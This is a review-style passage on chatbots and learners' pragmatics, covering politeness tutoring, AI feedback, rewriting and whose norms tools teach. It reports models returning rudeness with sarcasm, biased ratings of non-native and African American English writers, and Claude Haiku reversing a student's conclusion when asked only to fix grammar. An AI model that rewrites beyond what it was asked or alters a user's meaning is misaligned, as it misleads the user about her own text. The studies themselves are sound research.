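A learner could hardly use this as feedback, because she would have to notice that an answer was slightly worse than one she never saw and guess that her tone was the cause. If assertive prompts get better answers in Spanish, she may even learn to use wording that people would dislike. The prompts were also about subjects such as science and economics, so the results do not show how a model playing a professor would treat a blunt student.

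Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, had ChatGPT respond turn by turn to five filmed arguments over parking spaces. Under sustained abuse it increasingly answered rudeness with rudeness, often through sarcasm or insinuation instead of outright insults. They describe a conflict between two aims of its training, avoiding offensive language and responding as people do. Learners' mistakes are usually much milder than these arguments, perhaps a single sentence that is too blunt, and are not meant to offend.

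Tantucci and Culpeper cite work by Strachan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 did poorly at judging whether someone had unintentionally given offence. The model seemed to avoid drawing a conclusion, even when there were cues. A tutor needs to make the same judgement. An app can instruct a chatbot to react coldly to a rude request, but the instruction helps only if the model can recognise the rudeness and identify which community would object to it.

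Practice may also make people less polite. Mehta and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,684 participants in which users' politeness declined faster in sessions with AI than in sessions with another person. A human-like avatar slowed the decline. The participants were ordinary users, not language learners, and it is unknown whether the decline carries over to conversations with people.

### Lived experience and common ground

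Godwin-Jones has a more fundamental reason to doubt that chatbots can teach pragmatics. Models learn from text, whereas people learn what is appropriate by living among others. In conversation, people rely on common ground, the knowledge and experience that they share and know they share. People from different cultures start with less of it and build more as they talk by watching each other's responses. A chatbot has no experiences to share, so the user has to guide this process alone. He concludes that AI can supply the formulas for an apology but can't reliably judge when a particular person needs one, and that it can't replace practice with people.

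Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because ChatGPT had no life experience and still got nearly the same marks as the students. Godwin-Jones objects that the researchers helped ChatGPT by telling it, but not the students, how the speakers felt, for example apologetic or annoyed. This objection is mistaken, because according to the study's description of its method, the students received the same instructions, apart from the word "turns" in place of "sentences". But a weaker version of the objection holds, because neither ChatGPT nor the students had to work out how the speakers felt, which is often the hard part of a real conversation. ChatGPT also wrote both sides of each conversation, so it never had to deal with an unexpected reply.

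The near-parity result shows that a model can write conversations that a particular group of raters finds acceptable. That is enough for some purposes, such as producing sample dialogues in that group's variety of English, but the result doesn't show that the model can build an understanding with a learner. ChatGPT failed in the *Moby Dick* exchange, which comes closer to testing that ability.

The common-ground argument does not predict which mistakes a model will make. A model lacks life experience whether or not raters like what it writes, so that lack can't by itself explain why one sentence works and another doesn't. Models may also absorb more social knowledge from text than Godwin-Jones allows. In TaarofBench, for example, just translating the scenarios into Persian greatly improved the replies. Some of the failures in Waring's recordings also look like things engineers could fix,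 since a program doesn't need life experience to ask "Did you say *Moby Dick*?" If future voice models routinely ask such questions and learners still find them poor conversation partners, the argument will look stronger.

Godwin-Jones does see uses for chatbots, especially for beginners who have nobody else to talk to. He also passes on an interesting but so far speculative suggestion from Dombi and colleagues that the lack of common ground with a chatbot could be useful. Two people who use English as a shared second language often can't rely on the same idioms or background knowledge, so practice in adapting to a chatbot might prepare learners for such conversations.

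### What learners gained

Three recent studies tested language learners on speech acts before and after they practised with a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues tested undergraduates in Pakistan on requests, apologies and refusals. *The Impact of ChatGPT as a peer Interaction Partner* (Tahir, 2025) compared two groups of students of English at a university in Iraq. *A Design and Development Study on Integrating Generative AI* (Chou, 2026), a Taiwanese master's thesis, used a ChatGPT-based tutor called Refusal Buddy to teach learners of many nationalities how to refuse in Chinese.

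| | Pakistan | Iraq | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 50 | 60 | 18 |
| Practice | Four weeks with a purpose-built chatbot | Six weeks with ChatGPT | Lessons and practice with Refusal Buddy |
| Comparison group | None | 30 of the 60, who practised with classmates | None |
| Tests | DCTs, multiple choice, role-plays | DCTs, multiple choice, role-plays | Refusal tasks |
| Average score before and after | 58.4 and 76.2 | ChatGPT: 48.6 and 78.3; classmates: 49.1 and 65.2 | More appropriate and complete refusals, little gain in accuracy |
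| Delayed test | None | None | None |

All three report progress, but none had a comparison group, so it is impossible to say how much of it came from the chatbot. Students may do better on a second test because they have seen the first, or because of their other English classes. In the Taiwanese study, the learners also had explicit lessons on refusal strategies, and Nguyen's results suggest these would have helped even without the chatbot. The learners went from refusing in one turn with a single strategy to combining several strategies over two turns, but their tone became only slightly more natural. Chou also found that Refusal Buddy sometimes strayed from the scenario, and that its feedback was inconsistent and its suggestions formulaic.

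In the Pakistani chatbot study, scores rose by about 20 points for requests, 18.5 for apologies and 14.5 for refusals. The chatbot ran on Google's Dialogflow, where developers define what a bot should recognise and how it should respond. Which requests counted as polite therefore depended heavily on its designers, so these results are weak evidence of what learners pick up from a large language model.

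Tahir's study is the only one of the three with a comparison group, and its result looks impressive. The ChatGPT group gained 29.7 points, while their classmates in the comparison group gained 16.1. The groups finished 13.1 points apart, or about 1.6 standard deviations. Tahir reports an effect size of 1.45, but this seems to describe the ChatGPT group's improvement over its own earlier scores rather than its advantage over the classmates. It equals the ChatGPT group's t value (a measure of how clearly a change stands out from chance), 7.92, divided by the square root of the number of students, 30.

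There is also an error somewhere in Tahir's figures. For any group that takes a test twice, the t value is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, times the square root of the number of students. For the ChatGPT group this means the gains had a standard deviation of

29.7 × √30 / 7.92 ≈ 20.5

But the standard deviation of the gains can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, which is 15.7 (8.2 + 7.5). The classmates' figures are impossible for the same reason. The figures from Pakistan pass this check, but they imply that students who did well on the first test tended to do relatively badly on the second, which is unexpected in a group that ranged from elementary to upper-intermediate English. These may be reporting mistakes that leave the averages intact, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

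The comparison in Iraq also mixes the effect of the practice partner with the effect of feedback. ChatGPT corrected students on the spot and explained its corrections, while the classmates apparently just talked, so the difference in scores could come mostly from the feedback. A fairer trial would give the students who practise with classmates the same amount of correction, perhaps from a teacher, and test everyone again months later, as Nguyen did.

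Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give better evidence that chatbots help with language learning in general. Wang, Bibauw and colleagues (2026), in *Hype or hope?*, combined 67 studies with 4,544 participants and found an average effect of 0.61 standard deviations. Three earlier meta-analyses cited in *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* found an effect of about 0.50. Chatbots based on large language models had an effect of 0.64, not significantly different from that of older technology. The largest gains in language knowledge were in vocabulary, and the effect on comprehension was not significant.

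Effects were larger on delayed tests (0.92) than on immediate ones (0.58). This doesn't necessarily mean that learners kept improving, since studies with a delayed test may differ from the rest in other ways. Effects were about two and a half times as large when the test used the same mode as the practice, for example speech for both. Someone who practises refusals by typing may therefore improve less at refusing aloud than in writing.

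Wang and colleagues do not give a separate figure for pragmatics, and a chatbot could teach a lot of vocabulary without making a learner's requests any less blunt. Tahir's gap of 1.6 standard deviations is more than two and a half times the average that Wang and colleagues found, which is another reason to wait for a second trial before believing it.

### Whose norms the tests rewarded

A higher score shows that a learner has moved closer to the raters' standards. In the Pakistani study, two trained raters judged appropriateness, grammar and "sociocultural awareness", using a framework from 1980s research on requests and apologies. Rahman and colleagues do not say which society's norms the learners were supposed to be aware of. Many Pakistanis use English with each other, and what suits a colleague in Lahore may not suit one in London. Rahman and colleagues warn that most chatbots reflect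 Western norms of politeness and hierarchy, but their test was not designed to detect these norms.

Tahir favours formality more openly when analysing the practice conversations. He or she counts indirect requests, apologies, softening and formal forms of address, and the ChatGPT group used about twice as many of each. The examples show why this is a doubtful measure. In one, a student asks for an extension, and ChatGPT, playing the professor, grants two days. In the other, a student asks a classmate whether "the prof" will give them an extension, and the classmate says to just ask. Tahir criticises the second pair for using few politeness strategies and being too informal. But social distance and power are low between classmates, so they need very little softening under Brown and Levinson's formula. A student who addressed a friend as formally as the first student addressed the professor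 would sound odd.

Chou's scale has a similar risk. It gives credit for complete refusals that combine several strategies. That probably suits a refusal to a boss, but a close friend who suggests lunch may need only "Can't today, sorry!" If raters expect the same completeness in both cases, they will reward learners for saying too much to friends.

None of these studies shows that learners took on a biased norm, because none compared the learners with the community whose language they were learning. There are hints of it in Tahir's study, where one student said that ChatGPT had taught her to be less direct, and the group's requests became more indirect and apologetic. Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedge excessively in English, so the students may have been picking up ChatGPT's style. But they may equally have been learning to make requests in a way that English-speaking professors would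 appreciate.

Teachers could also pass on a model's bias deliberately. Godwin-Jones criticises a paper that recommends using ChatGPT's apologies to show Japanese learners of Chinese how to be more direct. He regards this as teaching them to behave like Westerners. He may be right, but Chinese speakers might apologise more directly than Japanese speakers. Finding out would require comparing ChatGPT's apologies with those of Chinese speakers.

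A study that tested for a biased norm would need to measure the target community and the chatbot as well as the learners. Here is an invented example, which counts how many requests to a classmate begin with an apology:

| | Requests that begin with an apology (%) |
|---|---|
| Native speakers in the target community | 15 |
| The chatbot, in the same situations | 60 |
| Learners before practice | 5 |
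| Learners after practice with the chatbot | 40 |
| Similar learners after practice with people | 15 |

On a test that gave marks for apologising, the chatbot group would show a large gain. The comparison shows that these learners' rate of apologising rose well above the community's and towards the chatbot's, while the rate among those who practised with people did not. This comparison only works in situations where the chatbot and the community differ. If both apologised 60% of the time, researchers could not tell from a rise to 40% whether the learners had picked up the community's norm or the chatbot's.

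## AI feedback and rewriting of learners' language

Feedback tools mark a learner's sentences and writing assistants replace them, whereas a conversation partner mostly leaves them alone. To do either well, a tool has to assess how polite the original is and whether that level of politeness suits the reader.

### How well models rate politeness

Labeling the strategies in a text, such as an apology or an excuse, seems to be the easy part of AI feedback. A presenter at a conference for language teachers in Japan used ChatGPT 4 to label the strategies in refusals that university learners and instructors of English wrote for a DCT with eight situations. After repeated changes to the definitions, examples and prompts, the labels were 99.91% accurate. That figure includes some human checking and apparently comes from the same refusals that guided the changes, so accuracy would probably be lower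 on new refusals.

Hints are harder for an AI to label than blunt replies. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents playing a social game, checked an AI judge of politeness strategies against human labels. The judge agreed with people on 91% of 43 sentences written to show a particular strategy, but on only 70% of 135 replies from Zhao and Hawkins's experiments. It recognised all 31 of the bluntest replies but only one of the 14 hints (off-record replies). The human labellers had an advantage because they knew each speaker's true opinion. For example, they could tell that "It was interesting" was a veiled criticism because the speaker had privately rated the performance at zero. An AI tutor that sees only a learner's email doesn't have this information unless the learner tells it what she meant.

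A tool can recognise a strategy but misjudge whether it fits the situation. The programme for *Pragmatics and Technology-Mediated Environments*, a session at the 2024 Pragmatics and Language Learning Conference at Indiana University, describes a test by Zohreh Eslami that used 60 scenarios calling for refusals and requests. ChatGPT wrote the responses, and then ChatGPT and human raters scored them for imposition, acquaintance and social status, which are R, D and P in Brown and Levinson's formula. The two sets of scores differed significantly only on imposition. Eslami concludes that ChatGPT tends to be overpolite. That would make sense, since a tool that overrates the imposition in a small favour will advise more softening than the favour needs. The lack of a significant difference on acquaintance and status does not show that those scores were the same.

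*Examining the Comparability of ChatGPT with Human Raters in Assessing Intercultural Competence* (Jeong, Liles and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project at Indiana University with 60 native speakers and 210 learners of East Asian languages. But the project was still under way, and it concerns cultural attitudes and behaviour more than politeness.

Teachers who want to know whether a model marks reliably may run the same prompt twice and compare the scores. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses artificial data to show why this is not enough. In the example, 120 imaginary learners ask a professor for an extension. Three models mark each request out of 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each, which makes 7,200 marks. Kishore then splits the variation in the marks by where it comes from. For a single mark from one model with one prompt,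 the reliability is

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) ≈ 0.74

The 1.089 measures real differences between the learners' requests. The other numbers measure disagreement about which requests are better, in order, between prompts, between models, between particular combinations of prompt and model, and between runs. Averaging five runs reduces only the last number and raises reliability to just 0.78. Using three models once each reduces the last three numbers and raises reliability to 0.87. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed at about 0.93, so a teacher who checked only that figure would have thought the reliability was excellent.

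Kishore invented the sizes of these errors, so they don't show how reliable real models are. The example also deliberately makes the models, unlike the human raters, give extra marks for length. The usual checks did not detect this fault because the models' average marks still correlated with the human ones at 0.88. Earlier research that Kishore cites found that real AI judges also favour longer texts. This matters for politeness because softeners and reasons add words, and a learner could raise her mark by padding a request that was already polite enough.

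Models also form something like an impression of the writer. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter or an extension, or declined a request, along with versions that native speakers had rewritten with the same content. In the first experiment, 1,536 Japanese people each read one email without knowing who wrote it and rated the writer on a five-point scale. They rated the learners lower than the native speakers by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for qualities such as intelligence, and 0.49 for being approachable, trustworthy and considerate.

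Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated the same kind of emails. All six also rated the learners lower on all three scales but understated the gap in warmth. The models' ratings varied with the learner's L1, while the human ratings did not vary significantly. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to finer differences in the text, whereas people react to the writer as a foreigner.

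Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is used for. A learner who wants to know how her email will strike a Japanese reader needs a prediction of that reader's reaction, prejudice included, and the models' predictions of warmth were too favourable. But a school that used the same model to award marks would be grading students partly on the unfavourable impression that non-native wording makes.

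### Judging and producing

It would be convenient if a model that writes good refusals could also be trusted to mark them. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested whether the two abilities go together, using 14 models and three tasks:

- Answering questions that contain a false assumption. For example, a good answer to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that there isn't one.
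- Choosing between words such as "the" and "a" in a sentence where the context makes one of them odd, as in "a sun".
- Completing a conclusion so that it follows from a set of statements.

Each task had one version in which the model supplied the answer or missing word and another in which it judged a finished answer or sentence. Many models, especially the smaller ones, did better at judging. On one set of questions, for example, Mistral 7B rejected false assumptions in only 2% of its own answers but judged over 30% of answers correctly.

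Part of that gap comes from the design of the false-assumption task. Sieker and Zarrieß told the judging model what the false assumption was, while the producing model had to notice it unaided. The word-choice task gives a fairer comparison, and there the pattern reversed for the strongest models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges.

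Judging an item correctly did not reliably predict a good answer on that item either. On the word-choice task, GPT-4o produced the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of those it had judged wrongly. On one set of questions with false assumptions, by contrast, it answered well on 97% of the items it had judged correctly and 3% of the others.

None of the tasks involved politeness, so the size and direction of the gap for requests and refusals are unknown. Developers should test separately how well a model produces language and how well it judges a learner's. Each of the Persian studies tested only one of these, and they used different models. TaarofBench asked models to produce a line, while Sakhaeirad and colleagues asked models to judge behaviour. An app's chatbot could play an Iranian host convincingly while the app's feedback wrongly approves of a learner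 who accepts the first offer of tea.

### Polished essays by Chinese-speaking students

Much of the concern about AI rewriting is homogenization, the loss of differences between writers or groups when they use the same tool. In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) looked for it in 106 argumentative English essays about part-time jobs for students or a smoking ban, written by upper-intermediate students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They had four models polish every essay, then counted several kinds of words, including those that address or include the reader, such as "you" and "we", and hedges such as "perhaps". The table gives the average per 1,000 words, the standard deviation (SD), and the SD divided by the average.

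| | Reader words: average | SD | SD ÷ average | Hedges: average | SD | SD ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17.16 | 22.86 | 1.33 | 7.97 | 8.62 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.92 | 5.58 | 2.91 | 7.88 | 5.83 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.55 | 3.16 | 0.69 | 3.98 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.72 | 6.61 | 2.43 | 8.68 | 7.09 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 3.77 | 8.10 | 2.15 | 6.50 | 6.35 | 0.98 |

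All four models removed most of the words that involve the reader. They also removed some of the rhetorical questions, and Gemini removed nearly all of them. Gemini cut hedges by half, GPT-4o left their average number almost unchanged, and DeepSeek added a few. So the common complaint that AI makes tentative writers sound certain is true of only some models.

One student began by asking whether restaurants should ban smoking and later wrote, "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant." GPT-4o's rewrite said the question had "sparked considerable debate" and replaced her statement about hating smokers with one about the health risks of second-hand smoke. The rewrite kept her opinion but no longer showed how strongly she felt about it.

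Liu and Zhu call this pragmatic flattening, arguing that the models replaced culturally preferred ways of building solidarity with an Anglo-American academic norm. The fall in reader words is far too large to be due to chance, but their explanation is open to several objections.

In their prompt, Liu and Zhu asked for much of what they found. They told the models to act as a professional academic editor and bring each essay up to "the standards of elite American/British academic discourse". Academic style guides commonly discourage "you" and rhetorical questions, so a human editor following these instructions might have removed them too. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that the prompt may have influenced the result and recommend a neutral one for comparison. They defend their choice as realistic because students often ask AI to make them sound native or professional. That is a good reason to care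 about the findings, but the result is evidence about what happens when students ask for elite English, not whenever they ask for help.

The study also did not compare these essays with essays by native speakers. "You" and "we" are common in student writing about everyday topics, and American students might well have used them just as often. If so, the models removed features of student writing in general rather than features of a particular culture.

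Lower standard deviations also don't by themselves show that diversity was lost. Liu and Zhu found that standard deviations fell for every kind of word and every model, and they treat this as mathematical evidence of homogenization. But the standard deviation has to shrink when nearly all the reader words disappear. Relative to the average, the variation in reader words more than doubled for GPT-4o, also rose for DeepSeek and Qwen, and fell only for Gemini.

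That ratio has its own weakness, because it tends to rise when words become rare. In a 250-word essay, a single "we" counts as 4 per 1,000, so an average of 1.92 probably means that most of GPT-4o's essays had none and a few had several. The hedges are better evidence. GPT-4o left their average almost unchanged, yet the standard deviation fell from 8.62 to 5.83. DeepSeek raised the average and still reduced the spread. In these two cases the essays became more alike, and smaller averages can't explain the change. Liu and Zhu give no separate figures for the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan, so their results don't show whether the lost variation was related to the students' regions.

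*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' revisions of their essays with language models' revisions of the same drafts. University students wrote the 86 essays, about self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised them using an expert's feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three models, including GPT-5 mini. They converted all the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

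In one case, Claude Haiku was asked only to correct a student's grammar. The student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A learner with limited English might not notice that her reason now contradicted her conclusion.

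This comparison makes it harder to attribute everything to Liu and Zhu's prompt. However, the students were revising their own work and naturally stayed close to what they meant, so the comparison doesn't show how a human editor would have revised it. It also measures meaning in general, so it can't show whether a human editor would have kept the Chinese-speaking students' "you" and "we".

### Emails before and after polishing

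When a student emails a professor, the professor's likely reaction matters more than academic style. According to Liu and Zhu, Y. Moon's 2025 study of L2 students' email requests to faculty found that ChatGPT replaced the students' politeness strategies with bald, very direct wording. If this is typical, it is worrying, because ChatGPT would be making students' emails ruder while improving their English.

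It would also be surprising if AI tools generally made emails blunt. Eslami found signs that ChatGPT is overpolite, and Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedge more than people do. Many learners' emails, like those of the Greek Cypriot students, are already direct, so there is often little politeness to remove. Liu and Zhu give no figures from Moon's study and do not describe what the students asked ChatGPT to do. ChatGPT may have cut long apologies and explanations, which could make an elaborate email more direct but still polite by many readers' standards. Moon's finding is a reason to test current tools on real requests, but it is not enough to conclude that they generally make emails blunt.

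Polishing had the opposite effect in a larger experiment. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, took messages, including requests, that people had already rated for politeness, hostility and other qualities. They gave four small open models each message with the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A separate program, trained on human text, estimated how polite each message was before and after polishing.

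Chen and Chen measured how much of the politeness signal survived by dividing two correlations:

retention = (correlation of estimates with human ratings after polishing) / (same correlation before polishing)

If polishing made every message more polite by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and retention would be 100%. Retention falls when the tool brings messages with different levels of politeness closer together or changes their order. Llama 3.1 changed 36% of the words or word pieces in a typical message, and its retention was 67%. Qwen3-14B changed only 10%, and its retention was nearly 100%. Across all the models and instructions, retention fell by about 7.8 points for each additional 10% of text changed.

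Rewording alone does not explain the loss. Chen and Chen also translated the messages into German and back, which changed 21% of the text but preserved at least 89% of every social signal. The loss under Llama came largely from the rude end of the scale, where the rudest fifth of the requests appeared 0.70 standard deviations more polite after polishing.

AI polishing helps a student whose request is rude by accident, because the professor never sees the pragmatic failure. But it disadvantages someone who meant to be firm, such as a tenant writing to a landlord for the third time about a broken boiler. The landlord may not be able to tell her message from a first, relaxed enquiry. Retraining the reading program on polished messages recovered only 54% of the lost politeness signal, so even a reader used to polished text would miss much of the difference.

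The messages came from ordinary users, not learners, and a program stood in for the reader. Larger commercial models may also be better at preserving a message's tone. But the link with the amount of rewriting suggests that asking for fewer changes is a simple precaution.

### Suggestions that appear while people type

Some assistants suggest words before the writer finishes a sentence. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested the effect of these suggestions on 60 Indian and 58 American crowdworkers. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the Tab key.

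Agarwal and colleagues used embeddings to compare each Indian text with each American text on the same topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.48 when no writers had AI suggestions and 0.54 when all of them did. The increase is 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

The increase in similarity could have come from Indians writing more like Americans or from Americans writing more like Indians. To distinguish between these, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions in one country with writers who had none in the other. With suggestions, Indians became more similar to unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans became more similar to unaided Indians by 0.12. They conclude that writing shifted mainly towards Western style.

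That reading is reasonable, but both effects are small, and the difference between them could have another cause. AI supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'. If GPT-4o moved everyone's writing towards a style typical of neither country, the Indians' writing would still have changed more because they accepted more of its text.

The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Without suggestions, 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote on four topics, which gives 24 × 29 × 4 = 2,784 pairs of texts. With suggestions, 36 Indians and 29 Americans gave 4,176 pairs. The tests treated these 6,960 pairs as independent, although they come from only 118 people and each unaided Indian text appears in 29 of them. One unusual writer can therefore affect more than a hundred pairs. The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 is still the best estimate, but its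 margin of error is much wider than the tests imply.

The leave requests are the most relevant texts for pragmatics, since their style could differ between the countries even when they don't mention national foods or holidays. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from an email's embedding whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 82.9% of the time for emails written without suggestions, but only 60% of the time for emails written with suggestions. That is only slightly better than always predicting "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time because 36 of the 65 writers with suggestions were Indian.

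This large drop is the study's best evidence that AI suggestions can erase differences in how people make requests, but it comes from few emails and does not show that the Indians' requests became American. The most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which Agarwal and colleagues describe as generic. If writers in both countries accepted the same stock phrases, the program would tell the two groups apart less accurately, even if neither had adopted the other's habits.

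Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether the suggestions had simply corrected the Indians' grammar. They ran a grammar checker over all the texts, with its spelling rules turned off because it flagged Indian names as mistakes. Errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans. If correction were the main cause of the convergence, the Indians' errors should have fallen more, so at least part of it must have another cause.

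The AI suggestions also changed what people wrote about. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are part of Diwali but also of many other festivals. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi.

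These participants differed from typical language learners. Nearly all the Indians said they spoke English, most had a degree, and they worked on a website that operates in English. They could recognise an unsuitable suggestion and knew enough English to replace it. A learner with less English might accept more suggestions, or might have fewer habits of her own for them to displace. Nobody rated the emails for politeness, so the study does not show whether an Indian boss would have preferred the original or the assisted version.

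### How much of their own style writers can keep

Writers can tell a tool to leave their style alone, but this helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had models from three companies rewrite personal stories and measured 13 features of style. The models made the stories less like speech, with fewer uses of "I" and longer words. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice made these changes about a third smaller but didn't alter their direction. Transcripts of spoken stories changed most, and recollections that were already fairly formal changed least. A model that moves every text towards one level of formality would produce this pattern. Such a model would do more harm to a learner's deliberately chatty message to a friend than to a learner's report.

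Editing AI text by hand also restores some of the variation between writers. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised AI drafts to suit their own style. Their versions varied more than the AI drafts but much less than what similar writers produced unaided. Each person's edited text was closer to their own unaided writing than to other people's, but it still resembled AI text more than human text. Restoring a personal style is harder for learners, who first need to know several ways of saying something.

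*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that AI rewriting of research abstracts also weakened traces of the writers' first language (L1), making it harder to detect. The drop was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after language models arrived. The paper describes this result as an upper bound because one model rewrote every abstract in full, whereas real authors use AI more selectively. A researcher may also be glad to lose these traces if reviewers would otherwise hold them against her. The traces include errors and awkward phrasing as well as habits the writer values, and measuring how easily the L1 can be guessed does not separate the two.

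### Why learners use these tools anyway

The penalty that Orita and colleagues measured is a strong argument for help. Japanese readers thought less of a learner's intelligence and warmth when she asked for the same thing in less native wording. Telling her to keep her own voice is poor advice if she is applying for a job and the reader will take that voice for incompetence. (The experiment used rewrites by native speakers, and Orita and colleagues leave open whether an AI rewrite would remove the penalty.)

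Writing in another language is also slow. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions cut the Indian participants' average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds. Somebody who writes twenty work emails a day in English might reasonably accept a few stock phrases to save time.

Studies of ChatGPT's feedback report that learners' drafts improve. In *The Impact of ChatGPT and Instructor Feedback on ESL Email Writing*, Mohd Adam, Wan Md Adnan and Sulaiman had 33 Malaysian students write an email, revise it with ChatGPT's feedback, and revise it again with an instructor's. Scores rose moderately after ChatGPT's feedback, mainly for grammar and vocabulary, and rose most after the instructor's. But the instructor's feedback always came second, and a third draft should be better than a first whoever comments on it. In *Direct vs. Reformulation Feedback through ChatGPT on EFL Learners’ Writings*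 (2025), 27 university students improved their drafts in the short term, whether ChatGPT corrected their errors or rewrote their sentences. An improved draft is useful to a learner who has to send it, but it does not show that she could write the next one without help.

Learners can learn something from a rewrite if they study it. In *Reformulation on Chinese EFL learners' email literacy*, two fairly advanced learners wrote an email together, compared it with a reworded version and with one by a native speaker, and then revised it separately. They mostly noticed pragmalinguistic features, as one would expect when a rewrite doesn't explain its changes. The study was small, and its learners could also talk to each other, unlike a student working alone who clicks "accept all".

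Students do not accept all AI feedback. In *Students’ Interaction with AI-mediated Feedback in Business English Writing*, 77 Korean university students received 1,804 AI comments on cover letters. They adopted rule-based corrections more often than context-dependent advice, and about a third of the comments led to further discussion with the AI. Students also felt safe asking it many questions. *Using ChatGPT for Revision in EFL Writing* (2025), which followed 16 Korean students, found that their decisions depended on how they saw their own proficiency and on whether a suggestion fitted their identity as writers.

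The Korean students were most selective about advice that depended on context. This includes nearly all advice on politeness, the kind models are most likely to get wrong. Being selective offers some protection against cultural bias, but the students may also have rejected good advice, perhaps because applying it took more work than adding a missing article. Selectiveness helps only if learners can tell good advice from bad, which they need to be taught.

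It is also easy to overestimate how much softening learners need. In *Email requests* (Winans, 2020), instructors from diverse language backgrounds judged non-native students' emails more polite than those of native English speakers, even though the non-native students used few of the grammatical forms that soften a request. A tool that counted those forms would have marked their emails down and added "I was wondering if" to requests that the instructors already considered polite.

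## Deciding whose norms a tool should teach

Nobody can measure a tool's cultural bias without first choosing a community to compare it with. Here is an invented chatbot that apologises in 60% of its refusals to colleagues:

bias = the tool's rate − the target community's rate

| Target community | Refusals with an apology (%) | Bias of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers in one English-speaking city | 60 | 0 |
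| Office workers in another | 30 | +30 |
| International staff who share English as an L2 | 80 | −20 |

The same chatbot is unbiased, apologizes too much or apologizes too little, depending on whose norms are the target. Retraining it to suit the second city would leave it 50 points below the international staff.

Researchers also have to choose whose norms to use. Nayeem and Rafiei used British English as their point of comparison, so a model that passed their test could still get Indian English wrong. Studies of learners usually compare them with native speakers. In *Identity and pragmatic performance of foreign language speakers*, Ishihara (2003) objected that this makes native speakers the only standard and treats any difference from them as a deficiency.

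### The case for native-speaker norms

The argument for native-speaker norms is mainly practical. Many of the people who decide whether a learner gets a job expect these norms, and they may think less of her for less native wording, as Orita and colleagues' Japanese readers did. Someone who needs to pass a language exam for a university place or a visa also has to satisfy the examiner, whatever she thinks of the examiner's standards. (How far this extends to politeness depends on the exam. It matters less where examiners mark mostly grammar and vocabulary.)

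AI may add to the pressure to use standard English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models rate texts in African American English and in standard American English. Every model rated the African American English texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable, though the gap in hireability was statistically significant in only 14 models. If employers screen applications with such models, applicants have a reason to write in the standard variety.

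But speakers of African American English are native speakers too. The practical argument therefore supports teaching the norms of the people who have power over the learner, whether they are native speakers of a prestigious variety or not native speakers at all. For example, a graduate applying for a job in Lahore needs to know what employers there expect.

A tool that teaches native-speaker norms is also easier to test than one based on the other positions, because a developer can collect refusals from a named group and check the tool against them.

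### World Englishes and English as a lingua franca

The linguist Braj Kachru divided the English-speaking world into three circles. The inner circle includes Britain and the United States. The outer circle includes former colonies such as India and Nigeria, where English has an official or institutional role. The expanding circle includes countries such as China, where people learn English as a foreign language. Kachru argued that outer-circle Englishes have their own norms and are not failed attempts at British English. On this view, a chatbot that "corrects" an Indian speaker's way of declining an invitation may be replacing one legitimate norm with another.

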